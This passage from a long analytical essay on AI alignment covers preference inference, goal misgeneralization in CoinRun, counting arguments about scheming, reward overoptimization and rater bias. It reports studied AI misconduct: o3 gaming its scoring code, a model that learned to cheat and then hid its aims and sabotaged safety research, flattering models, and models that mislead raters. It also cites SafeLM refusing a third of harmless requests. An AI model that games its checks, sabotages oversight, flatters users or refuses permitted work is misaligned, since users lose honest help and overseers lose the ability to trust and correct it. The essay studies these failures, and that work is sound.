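The theorem doesn't determine what the utilities should be. Suppose the prizes are a car, a boat and a goat, and Ann likes them in that order. We can set u(car) = 1 and u(goat) = 0, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If she thinks a certain boat is just as good as a 40% chance of the car and a 60% chance of the goat, then u(boat) = 0.4. Any other value between 0 and 1 would be equally consistent with the theorem, and so would any other ranking of the prizes.

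An agent that always prefers one of any two prizes can have eight patterns of preference over three prizes. Six are rankings and two are circles, and the conditions rule out only the circles. With ten prizes there are about 35 trillion patterns, and the conditions exclude all but about one in ten million. That still leaves 3,628,800 rankings, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to another.

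Theorems of this kind are often called coherence theorems, and the usual argument for obeying them is that incoherent agents lose by their own standards. Someone who prefers the car to the boat, the boat to the goat and the goat to the car might pay a little for each swap and end up poorer with the prize they started with. The world can correct preferences this way, though the agent can also avoid the loss by refusing to trade. But losing money doesn't show the agent which preference to give up, because dropping any one of the three leaves a consistent ranking, and each ranking has a different favourite. This is the sense in which Yudkowsky, in his list for MIRI, can describe several sets of values as coherent once their holder has reflected on them.

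The theorem rules out even less if an outcome can include everything that happens along the way. An agent that enjoys swapping enough to pay for it isn't making a mistake when its swaps bring it back to what it started with. If outcomes are described in that much detail, any behaviour fits some set of preferences.

### What behaviour reveals about preferences

An AI could try to learn people's values by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the limits of this approach. They model a person as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

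For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. Ruth might want her grandson to win and choose sensibly, or she might want to win herself and reliably pick the worst way to do it. She could also want nothing and pick tails from habit, or find picking tails rewarding in itself. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

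A preference for simple hypotheses helped a learner approach the truth when making predictions, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here. A perverse planner paired with the opposite reward function takes only slightly longer to describe than the sensible pair it mirrors. The explanation from habit is simpler than a realistic account of someone's motives and biases, because it requires little more than a description of the behaviour. A preference for short descriptions could therefore favour a wrong answer. This part of their argument is not a complete proof, because description lengths again depend on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the realistic account is the shortest. They argue that the result should hold for any reasonable language, but no one has settled which languages count as reasonable.

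They also use an earlier result to show how large the loss may be. If an AI knows nothing about which reward function is correct, then whatever it does, there is some possible reward function by which it suffers at least half the worst-case loss.

An observer can resolve this ambiguity by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that observation alone can't supply. Anyone who sees Ruth smile when the boy wins will assume that people smile when they get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions. An AI might acquire them too, but only from people, since more facts about coins and bets would not supply them. People face the same difficulty when they try to infer an AI's values from its outputs, and the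 assumptions that work for other people may be wrong for an AI.

### When training examples can tell two values apart

Developers can choose an AI's training examples and label the right answers, as well as observe its behavior. Suppose a model might come to value either helping users or pleasing them, and in all 10,000 training cases the helpful answer is also the pleasing one. The labels are then equally probable under both hypotheses, so even ten million such cases would not change the odds between them.

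Now suppose the hypotheses predict different labels in 100 more cases, where users ask about bad plans and would rather not hear that the plans are bad. The raters mean to reward help, but a random 5% of their labels are wrong. A correct label has a probability of 0.95 if help is the intended value and 0.05 if pleasing is, so it multiplies the odds in favour of help by 0.95/0.05 = 19. A wrong label divides them by 19. Three correct labels give odds of 6,859 to 1. With 95 correct labels and 5 wrong ones, the odds are 19⁹⁰, or about 10¹¹⁵, to 1.

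So values can be learned in principle, and a few well-chosen examples can outweigh a huge number of ambiguous ones. (If raters consistently favour flattery in these cases, the same arithmetic favours the wrong value, which the next section covers.) A real network doesn't weigh two neat hypotheses by Bayes' rule, but the calculation still shows how beliefs and values differ. Once the reporter left, the tosses began to favour the true theory without anyone having to plan that test. For values, someone has to foresee which situations will separate the intended value from its rivals, and then label them.

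### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a version where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The reward was 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, so it specified exactly what the developers wanted. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

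During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same actions, and the agent learned the easier goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent can't do anything sensible in new conditions. They think it requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and another goal that correlates with the intended one during training but diverges from it later. Since nearly any realistic task meets both conditions, they think the outcome depends mostly on which goals are easy for a particular network to learn.

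"Go right" was only a guess about what the agent had learned, because "go to the wall" would explain the same behaviour. To test which goal it had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that estimated how well things were going, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the agent's actions had learned different goals, and neither goal was to reach the coin.

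Agents made similar substitutions in the other experiments. In one maze game, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless.

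CoinRun has been a standard illustration of the argument ever since, but the remedy required only a small change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at seeking the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. As in the calculation above, a few distinguishing cases produced most of the improvement. The remedy worked less well in the maze experiments, where agents kept relying on the goal's location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

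Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct an agent's goal in *CoinRun* without any rewards in the new levels. Their ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, hardly more than a program that just kept moving right (55.50%). In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it. Their own method explored 50 of the new levels, compared them with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin 65.42% of the time. This rose to 71.70% when a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the right one.

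This is a company's report on its own proprietary algorithm, and the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. But the experiment does show that the missing information amounted to a single choice between two goals. A person had to make that choice because nothing in the new levels favoured one goal over the other.

### Whether the number of possible goals matters

Some people argue that training will probably produce an unintended goal, because so few of the possible goals are the intended one. This is called a counting argument. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked a version that Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report on scheming, where an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims. In that version, a great many goals would lead a model to scheme and only a few specific ones would make it perform well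 honestly, so we should expect training to find a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and a function could fit all 992 examples while giving any of 19,999 answers to each of the others. Almost all of these functions are useless on new sums, but the network generalized to new sums. Networks can represent the useless functions too. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and no better than chance on other data. These networks lay close to ones that generalized, yet ordinary training reliably found the ones that generalized. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible goals is no evidence of which one training will find,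 and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Several commenters under the essay replied that the count ignored the fact that networks with very different parameters can behave identically. A simple rule leaves more parameters free to take any value. Suppose a memory holds 1,000 bits. A rule that takes up 200 of them leaves 800 free, so 2⁸⁰⁰ settings of the memory implement it. A table of memorized answers that takes up 700 bits leaves 300 free, so only 2³⁰⁰ settings implement it. Counted this way, the general rule is far more common, which matches what happened with addition. The counting argument can therefore meet the objection by giving simple goals more weight, but its conclusion then depends mostly on simplicity, and the question becomes whether the intended values are the simplest ones that fit the training data.

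In CoinRun, the agent learned a simple goal, generalized it smoothly and missed the coin. It did not pick a bizarre goal at random from an enormous set, as a bare counting argument might suggest. When 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent learned to seek the coin. As a commenter observed, this result supports Belrose and Pope, because countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels.

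Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a goal that training could get wrong. Philosophers have asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is after flies or small black dots, and Belrose and Pope think the question has no precise answer. In their view, attributing a goal to a system is a way of summarizing its behaviour, and training only has to produce systems that "behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". They add that networks are unlikely to keep a general planning ability separate from a slot for the goal, as the chess program does, because learning to serve every possible goal is inefficient. The CoinRun agent seems to support this, since its parts were pursuing different things. But it still ran past the coin, so a system can misgeneralize without a goal slot. And Yudkowsky is worried about scenarios that developers can't safely include in training.

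Another commenter explained why a very capable system might be harder to correct than the CoinRun agent. If a system understands that it is in training and has aims of its own, then for almost any aim its best strategy is to give the answers the trainers want. A system that aims to help and one that aims to please would then both give the helpful answer in all 100 cases from the earlier calculation, so those cases would no longer distinguish them. The odds would stay the same whichever cases the trainers chose. The commenter accepted that such scheming is far beyond a CoinRun agent and doubted whether it is a good way to think about today's language models. The counting dispute therefore depends on whether training produces such a system, which a count of goals can't settle.

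*counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, takes a position between the two sides. It begins with a puzzle about the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. The puzzle has no single correct answer until someone specifies how to draw the line. Likewise, the proportion of goals that are friendly to people depends on how we describe the space of goals and how training picks from it.

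A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of goals under almost any description that didn't have human values built in. The writer answered with an analogy from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce something as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. We don't know how hard it would be to set up a training process that produces friendly goals as regularly. The writer conceded that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. That seems about right. There are so many coherent goals that we shouldn't assume the intended one will appear by default, but counting them is a poor way to estimate how often it will.

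### A simple model of drift

The counting dispute is about which values training produces. The argument also concerns what happens to them afterwards, and a simple model makes it easier to see what is in dispute. The numbers in it are invented for illustration. Let x be the distance between a system's values and the intended ones, so that x = 0 is a perfect match. At each step, some pull removes a fraction k of the distance, and a random disturbance is added:

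x becomes (1 − k)x + noise

If the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is 0.1 and the system starts at 0, the typical distance from the intended values is:

| Pull (k) | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |

With any pull at all, the spread eventually stops growing. With none, it keeps growing with the square root of the number of steps.

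Prediction errors and failed plans pull beliefs toward accuracy, at least where feedback is good. The dispute is about the size of k, the strength of this pull, for values. Bushnaq's claim that a small mismatch tends to stay corresponds to a k of zero with little noise, so a system that starts 0.5 from the intended values remains about that far from them. Soares's sharp left turn would be a steady push in one direction. A push of 0.01 per step moves the system 10 units in 1,000 steps if k is zero, but if k is 0.1, the system settles only about 0.1 from the intended values.

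A system may also protect its own values and undo changes to them, but this would return it to whatever values it had when it began protecting them. If those differed from the intended values, self-correction would preserve the difference.

Real values are not a single number, and it isn't obvious what counts as a step. A deployed AI whose parameters no longer change might not drift in this sense, though new situations, stored notes or further training could still change its behavior. In the drift model, the pull on values need not be as strong as the pull on beliefs to keep them close. With a k of 0.01, a tenth of the strongest pull in the table, the typical distance never exceeds 0.71. Whether that is close enough depends on how much harm a system can do at that distance.

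## Whether training feedback can correct values as the world corrects beliefs

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar collected arguments for and against the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. One of the arguments against it was that training can correct a model's values in the same way as its beliefs. Reality corrects the beliefs through a loss that developers compute on data about the world, and developers also compute a loss on data about people's preferences, which corrects the values. They already put great effort into examples of safe behaviour, and AI could help them write far more.

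*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* makes a similar case based on what deep learning has already achieved. Almost no possible program writes fluent English or produces realistic pictures, yet trained models do both. If enough data let developers train those models, it is hard to see what would stop them from training one to act as a good person would.

The symmetry argument is right that gradient descent works the same way whether the error was in a sum or in a piece of advice. If half of the training examples concern good conduct, a model gets a great deal of correction about conduct. The dispute is about where that correction leads.

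### Where ratings pull

Yudkowsky replied to the symmetry argument under Kumar's post. He wrote that "Alignment doesn't hit back, the loss function hits back", and that the loss function doesn't capture what people want. For example, a model can also raise its ratings by deceiving the raters.

A small change to the drift model in the previous section shows what he means. In that model, each step removed a fraction k of the distance x between a system's values and the intended ones. Ratings instead pull a system towards whatever the raters reward. If that point lies at a distance b from the intended values, then

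x becomes (1 − k)x + kb + noise

Suppose each step of feedback moves a system's values, on average, a tenth of the remaining distance (k = 0.1) toward a target that is 0.5 away from the intended values (b = 0.5). A system that starts with exactly the intended values will on average be 0.33 away from them after 10 steps and about 0.5 away after 100. A larger k only gets it there sooner. Preference data could therefore correct a model as strongly as facts do and still leave it with the wrong values.

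Yudkowsky explains in items 18 to 20 of his list for MIRI why he expects b to be well above zero. In item 18, he says that a rating isn't a ground truth about whether an output was aligned. The training process can receive the same high rating whether an answer is good, the answer fools the rater, or a powerful enough system has taken the rater's place.

In item 19, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to use losses and rewards to make a system care about particular things in the world rather than the signals those things give off. If a hospital rewards a cleaning robot whenever a camera shows a clean ward, the robot could earn the reward by cleaning the ward or by hanging a photograph of a clean ward in front of the lens. Yudkowsky argues that no function of a camera's pictures is high only when the world behind the camera is safe. He accepts that people came to care, at least in part, about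 things around them, and that an AI might do so by accident.

According to item 20, raters make regular, predictable mistakes. The best predictor of people's ratings therefore predicts their mistakes along with their good judgements. If raters reliably give flattery higher ratings, a reward model that does the same will have a lower loss than one that doesn't. Improving the reward model then brings it closer to the raters' actual judgements, but not necessarily to what they would want if they saw the mistake.

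### Sixty wrong labels in a hundred

Item 20 can puzzle even people who accept that raters make mistakes. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* opens with a careful reader of the list who says he strongly doesn't understand it. One reason for doubt is that wrong labels often do little harm. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled picture of a handwritten digit to a network's training data, and the network still learned to read digits with over 90% accuracy. A random label is right one time in ten, so each picture had about 11 correct labels and about 10 for each wrong digit, which left the correct digit as the most common label.

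In the previous section's example, 100 training cases distinguished helping users from pleasing them, and 10,000 others did not. Mislabeling a random 5% of those 100 cases did no harm, but mistakes that all lean the same way don't cancel out.

Now suppose that the raters like hearing that their plans are good, and mislabel 60 of the 100 cases. The learner still assumes that 5% of labels are wrong, so each label still changes the odds by a factor of 19, and the odds in favour of help become:

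19⁴⁰ / 19⁶⁰ = 19⁻²⁰

The learner now favours pleasing people by about 4 × 10²⁵ to 1. If the other 10,000 labels are all correct, a random audit would find about 99.4% of the ratings accurate. Collecting more ratings from the same people would make this worse. With 1,000 distinguishing cases and the same share of mistakes, the odds would rise to 19²⁰⁰ to 1.

A learner that trusted its raters less would be less certain but no more correct. If it assumed 40% of labels were wrong, each label would change the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and it would still favour, by about 3,300 to 1, the hypothesis that raters want to be pleased. If it had no fixed view of the raters' reliability, it couldn't decide, because raters who want help and get 60% of the labels wrong produce these labels exactly as often as raters who want to be pleased and get 40% wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann found this ambiguity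 between what people want and how well they pursue it.

A few careful labels might not be enough either. Suppose experts label 20 new cases that distinguish helping from pleasing, and get 19 right. This multiplies the odds in favour of help by 19¹⁸, but the learner still favours pleasing by 361 to 1 if it trusts all labellers equally. The developers would have to throw out the biased labels or give the experts' labels more weight, and either would require first knowing which labels were biased.

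### Who checks the raters

If developers notice that a model flatters people, they can change their instructions to the raters and train again. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Kumar's post that this only moves the problem. Whatever people use to notice problems is then the real feedback signal, and it is also unreliable, since people often can't tell what went wrong even in hindsight. He concluded that alignment of strong optimizers has to rest on something other than feedback, but he didn't claim it was impossible.

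Another commenter thought people were inconsistent mostly in borderline cases, where a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic. The commenter expected people to reliably object to being killed if they understood what a plan would do, and thought AI assistants could help them understand it. Wentworth answered that the assistants would need training too, and that the only feedback on whether they had helped would again come from people. He added that using assistants would work only if exposing a deception were easier than creating one in almost every case, because a system under strong pressure to score well would end up exploiting the exceptions.

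Wentworth's point is strongest where harm is slow or hidden. In other cases, raters can learn from later events what a model did. If a model that manages a company's accounts steals money, the bank balance will eventually be wrong, whatever anyone thought of the model's reports. The discrepancy then corrects the raters' beliefs about what the model did, just as prediction errors correct other beliefs. The raters must still decide what they want the model to do, but that is their role in training. The correction comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

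### Whether a reward has to be safe to maximize

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to an assumption behind much of this debate, that a trained system will aim at reward. He argues that reward is a means of changing the system during training and need not become its goal. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it a treat for lifting its front paws, though that isn't what she ultimately wants. Suppose a model says that it hates dogs and then, when asked, denies having said so. The trainer penalizes the lie, which weakens whatever patterns of computation produced it. The model might learn to be honest where a person would lie, or it might learn something much stranger, but it won't necessarily learn to want high ratings.

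Turner thinks the human brain is a better comparison than evolution. People learn from reward signals in their brains throughout their lives. They probably value those signals to some extent, but they don't generally live to maximize them. If reward had to be safe to maximize to produce good values, it would be surprising that people came to care about their children and friends.

In the discussion under Kumar's post, another commenter offered tic-tac-toe as a case where the reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise) does capture what the developer wants. Turner replied that a system could also get a perfect score by tampering with the reward, or by playing perfectly in training and doing something terrible afterwards. But in practice, training on this reward produces good players. He concluded that asking whether a reward "captures" a goal is the wrong question. A reply quoted in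 *Four usages of loss in AI* defends the phrase as a placeholder for something that nobody understands yet. On this view, anyone who had an aligned way of training a novelist should be able to explain what achieving the goal of "writing good novels" means for an algorithm, and how their training finds an algorithm that does it.

After later discussing the matter in person with Wentworth, Turner came to agree that developers can't align an AI by watching whether it does good things and adjusting the training, unless they have some theory for interpreting what they see. He still didn't accept that using human approval as a reward would obviously fail.

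Turner's distinction implies that training with a reward that would be dangerous to maximize does not necessarily produce a dangerous system. But a good reward does not guarantee a good system either. The reward in CoinRun was correct, and the agent still learned to run past the coin. The 60 wrong labels also still do damage on his account, because each one reinforces whatever produced the flattering answer. So imperfect ratings could produce good values on his view, but developers have no assurance that they will.

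Whether feedback can correct an AI's values may depend on the kind of training. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that it is easy to get today's language models to behave helpfully and honestly because they learned by imitating people. It predicts that later systems will learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards for the results. Because programmers write the rules for these rewards in code rather than ordinary language, it expects the return of an old failure, in which an AI follows its instructions literally, without common sense.

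### Why flawed feedback harms values more than skill

Badly aimed training can still teach skill, as in the Spanish Wikipedia example from Bushnaq's 2026 post. He argues that the same is not true of the intended values, which may even raise the loss.

Suppose a model has something like human empathy, and developers train it on ten million calculus problems. It may spend some of its reasoning on whether this is a good use of its time, or on what its overseers think of it. A model with a narrower interest in solving calculus problems will do slightly better, so training will favour that interest. A sincere model will also score lower than an agreeable one if raters prefer agreement. Training could therefore select against the intended values on the cases the developers chose, even without any change in conditions. Bushnaq expects the problem to grow as training relies more on long tasks that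 leave the model much freedom, because developers find it harder to guess which motives will score best on them.

This argument shows the direction of a pressure but not its size. If empathy makes a model use a few extra words in every 10,000, the pressure against it is slight, and other training could easily outweigh it. The pressure would be much greater on tasks where the best-scoring strategy is to cheat, since a model that refused to cheat would always score lower.

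Other proponents of the argument add that skills support one another in a way that values don't. Whatever makes a system better at one video game tends to make it better at others, while a system with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the other half. A critic replied that ordinary training supplies this pressure, because once a model has learned not to lie, trainers can penalize it for telling the truth to Nazis, and they can give finer feedback as its mistakes become subtler. This is a good answer for cases that trainers think of and judge correctly, but a gap in a skill tends to show up even if nobody thought of it, at least where feedback from the world is quick.

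### What happens when models optimize for ratings

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the harm done by relying on imperfect ratings. They needed a standard they could consult as often as they liked, so they replaced human judgement with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

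The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original, which measures how far its answers have moved. When the researchers optimized by generating n answers and keeping the one that the proxy liked best, this curve fitted the gold score:

gold score = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β ln d). In both, α describes the initial gain and β how quickly over-optimization destroys it. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve for choosing among n answers gives:

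| Answers to choose from (approx.) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The peak comes at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles both the distance a model can move before its score starts to fall and the best score it can reach. In the experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't, and worked much like stopping training early.

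Nisan Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in 2020 with human judges instead of a gold model. As they let a summarization model move further from its starting point, the reward model's scores for its summaries kept rising, while people's preference for them rose and then fell.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training with human feedback makes a model's errors harder to spot. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether the model's answers were right. After training, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. People with more time would probably have caught more of the errors, but a developer who needs a great many ratings can't give raters hours for each answer.

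Flattery supplies the kind of one-sided mistake that the 60 wrong labels represent. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Flattering models left people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. The researchers didn't train a model on those ratings, so the study measures the bias in the signal and not what training would make of it. (The section on law and markets discusses the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew that year.)

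Automatic scores can be just as misleading when a model has some control over them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reported that OpenAI's model o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, compared with fewer than 1% on a broader set of software tasks. In the research tasks, the agents could read the code that scored them. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of conduct matched what the user wanted, it said no all ten times, so it evidently wasn't gaming the scoring because it misunderstood the user's wishes.

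Gaming a score can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2025, told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat and, without any training towards wider misconduct, also began to reason about hiding its aims. When they had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary chat training made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted as an agent.

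The researchers then changed only the training instructions, which now said that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. This is good evidence for Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what it reinforces, since nearly the same rewarded behaviour led to quite different conduct elsewhere. It is less encouraging about how well developers can predict that effect. The researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and supplied the idea of cheating, so the 12% is a poor guide to how often ordinary training goes wrong.

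### What a good enough signal would need

In the example of helping and pleasing, ratings only have to be right more often than wrong on the cases that distinguish the two values. If 45% of the labels in 1,000 such cases were wrong, the learner would typically still favour helping by around 19¹⁰⁰ to 1. Developers should therefore measure accuracy on those cases separately, since average accuracy over all ratings can be high even when most ratings on those cases are wrong. They should look at cases where a rater's comfort conflicts with a user's interests, where a false answer is easier to believe than a true one, and where the model can influence its own score.

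Raters would also need to see more of what an answer led to. Someone who rates business advice after a year will be harder to flatter than someone who rates it on the spot, but the feedback then becomes as rare and late as the feedback the adviser gets on company purchases. Developers can combine many quick ratings with a smaller number of slow ones that carry more weight.

The fitted curves also suggest a limit on optimization. Training should stop near the peak of the true score, but the proxy can't show where that is because its own score keeps rising. Developers need a separate measure, kept out of training, to find the peak. That measure becomes less reliable if they repeatedly discard models that do badly on it, because this selects for models that pass it, including any that pass by fooling it. A good measure is therefore worth using sparingly, which limits how often developers can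 check a system that is trained more or less continuously.

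## The reply that values are easier to learn than skills

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. He had read in a paper on training with human feedback that the model that scores answers usually generalizes better than the model that writes them, and he thought this might hold well beyond that training method. If so, a system's sense of which outcomes are good would carry over to situations where it didn't yet know how to bring them about.

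Millidge argues that because people love to discuss values, a model that learns to predict their writing also learns a lot about what they approve of, with almost no extra training. The struggles of AI agents suggested to him that acting effectively for long periods in a complicated world is much harder to learn. He gives five reasons for thinking that values are easier to learn than skills.

### Small reward models

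Developers often make a reward model by attaching a small network, sometimes a single layer, to a large language model. Suppose the language model has 8 billion parameters and represents each answer as a list of 4,096 numbers. A single layer that turns the list into a score needs one weight per number, or about one weight for every two million parameters in the language model. Millidge infers that judging is easy compared with acting. He adds that language models can already tell ethical from unethical conduct, and that their judgements aren't obviously worse than people's.

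The layer can be so small because the large model already represents the answer's meaning. This is good evidence against the idea that human values are too complicated for a network to learn. But a value that takes few parameters is also easy to get wrong. Changing the sign of one weight can reverse a system's goal, as with the two robots that arranged the photos identically. A small reward model also learns the raters' mistakes. In the OpenAI experiments, larger reward models held up under more optimization.

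### Caution under uncertainty

Millidge also argues that uncertainty does less damage to values than to skills. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it's bad and will generally do fine. An agent that isn't sure how the world works has no such simple rule, because it has to explore the right amount. He accepts that caution is often a poor policy for an agent that must learn by trying things, but he doesn't want a powerful AI to experiment much with values.

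This works only if the system has low confidence in the cases it could get wrong. The learner misled by flattering labels was almost certain of the wrong value, so a rule for doubtful cases would never have applied. Developers could train several reward models and use the lowest score, which would help wherever the scores differed. But if all the models learned from the same raters, they would all score flattery too highly.

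Caution also makes a system less useful. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested SafeLM, a small model whose developers had built safety into its training data. It resisted attempts to extract harmful answers well, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for the models the researchers trained themselves. A company has a commercial reason to train that much caution away. Refusing to act can also do harm, as when an assistant monitoring a patient waits until it is certain before calling a doctor.

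### Checking a proof and checking for security holes

Millidge's theoretical argument is that judging something is easier than producing it. Suppose a mathematical proof has 50 steps, and the rules allow ten possible moves at each step. Checking the proof means reading 50 steps, while finding it by trying every sequence could take 10⁵⁰ attempts. Mathematicians search much more cleverly, but nobody has found a general method that finds proofs about as quickly as a computer can check them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

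Some value judgements are easy to make even when acting on them takes rare skill. Almost anyone can see that a cheap cure for malaria would be good, but very few people could help to make one.

Computer security is different because it's easier to show that a program has a hole than that it has none. An attacker can demonstrate a hole by sending one message that breaks in, and anyone can check by sending it again. To show that there is no hole, a reviewer has to establish that no message the program could receive would break in. A program that accepts 100-byte messages has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, which is far too many to test. A programmer may well write a secure program without being able to show that it's secure. Sometimes she can supply a formal proof that is easy to check, but it covers only the kinds of attack that its definitions include.

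Judging an AI's plans is often more like the security case. If a system produces a million lines of code and says they will find a cure and do nothing else, people can easily judge that result, but to judge the code they have to predict everything it will do. Predicting consequences is a skill, so a system's judgement of plans can't be much better than its understanding of the world, even if its judgement of described outcomes can.

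Checking gets harder still when the producer is trying to pass. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, a system that makes 500 independent attempts has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of getting at least one bad answer accepted. Millidge himself says that a reward model may have weaknesses, and that a system much more powerful than the reward model could find them if developers optimized it directly against that model without restraint. He adds that current systems typically are much more powerful than their reward models. The remark that prompted his argument may therefore be true of ordinary answers but false of answers that a strong optimizer has selected.

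### Critics and children

Millidge draws two of his arguments from human life. The first is that people are much better at judging outcomes than at achieving them, and he cites the number of critics as evidence. He thinks nearly all human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. The second is that children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they can get it.

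Voters, however, can look at the same presidency and call it excellent or disastrous. If Millidge's claim is that each voter judges correctly by his or her own values, it means only that agents are good at applying the values they have, which the argument about reality and values already accepts. For example, the model that wants its users to depend on it would easily recognize a dependent user as a success.

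The comparison with children has the same weakness. A toddler knows that she wants the biscuit, but developers are like her parents, who want her to care whether her brother gets half. She may take years to learn that, even though she probably starts with some feeling for other people.

Millidge has a stronger case when he says that preferences can cover things one lacks the skill to do. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes says that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is against making one. If developers could give a model that preference, the model would have it before it had the ability. It would not have to learn its values again for each new ability, but this assumes that it acquired the preference in the first place.

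### Understanding values and acting on them

Millidge concludes that AI systems are increasingly likely to be able to understand human values. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree, because their argument is about what a system aims at. A con artist has to understand his victim's hopes to exploit them. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 gamed scores even though it could tell that users didn't want this. A model that aims to help and a model that aims to please would both understand people better as they became more capable, so better understanding is little evidence of which aim a model has.

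Millidge considers it trivial to give a planning agent a particular goal, but says he doesn't fully understand how developers instil values in the part of a system that acts from learned habits without planning. He also regards the question of which values to instil as unresolved.

Even a belief that a model expresses consistently may influence it less than it seems to. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a model on invented documents that presented a kind of cheating as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of that cheating, even when challenged. But when the researchers rewarded it for cheating, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. As in Anthropic's experiment, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the broader misalignment. The documents could steer later learning when they linked things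 the model had not previously associated, but they did not override an association it already had.

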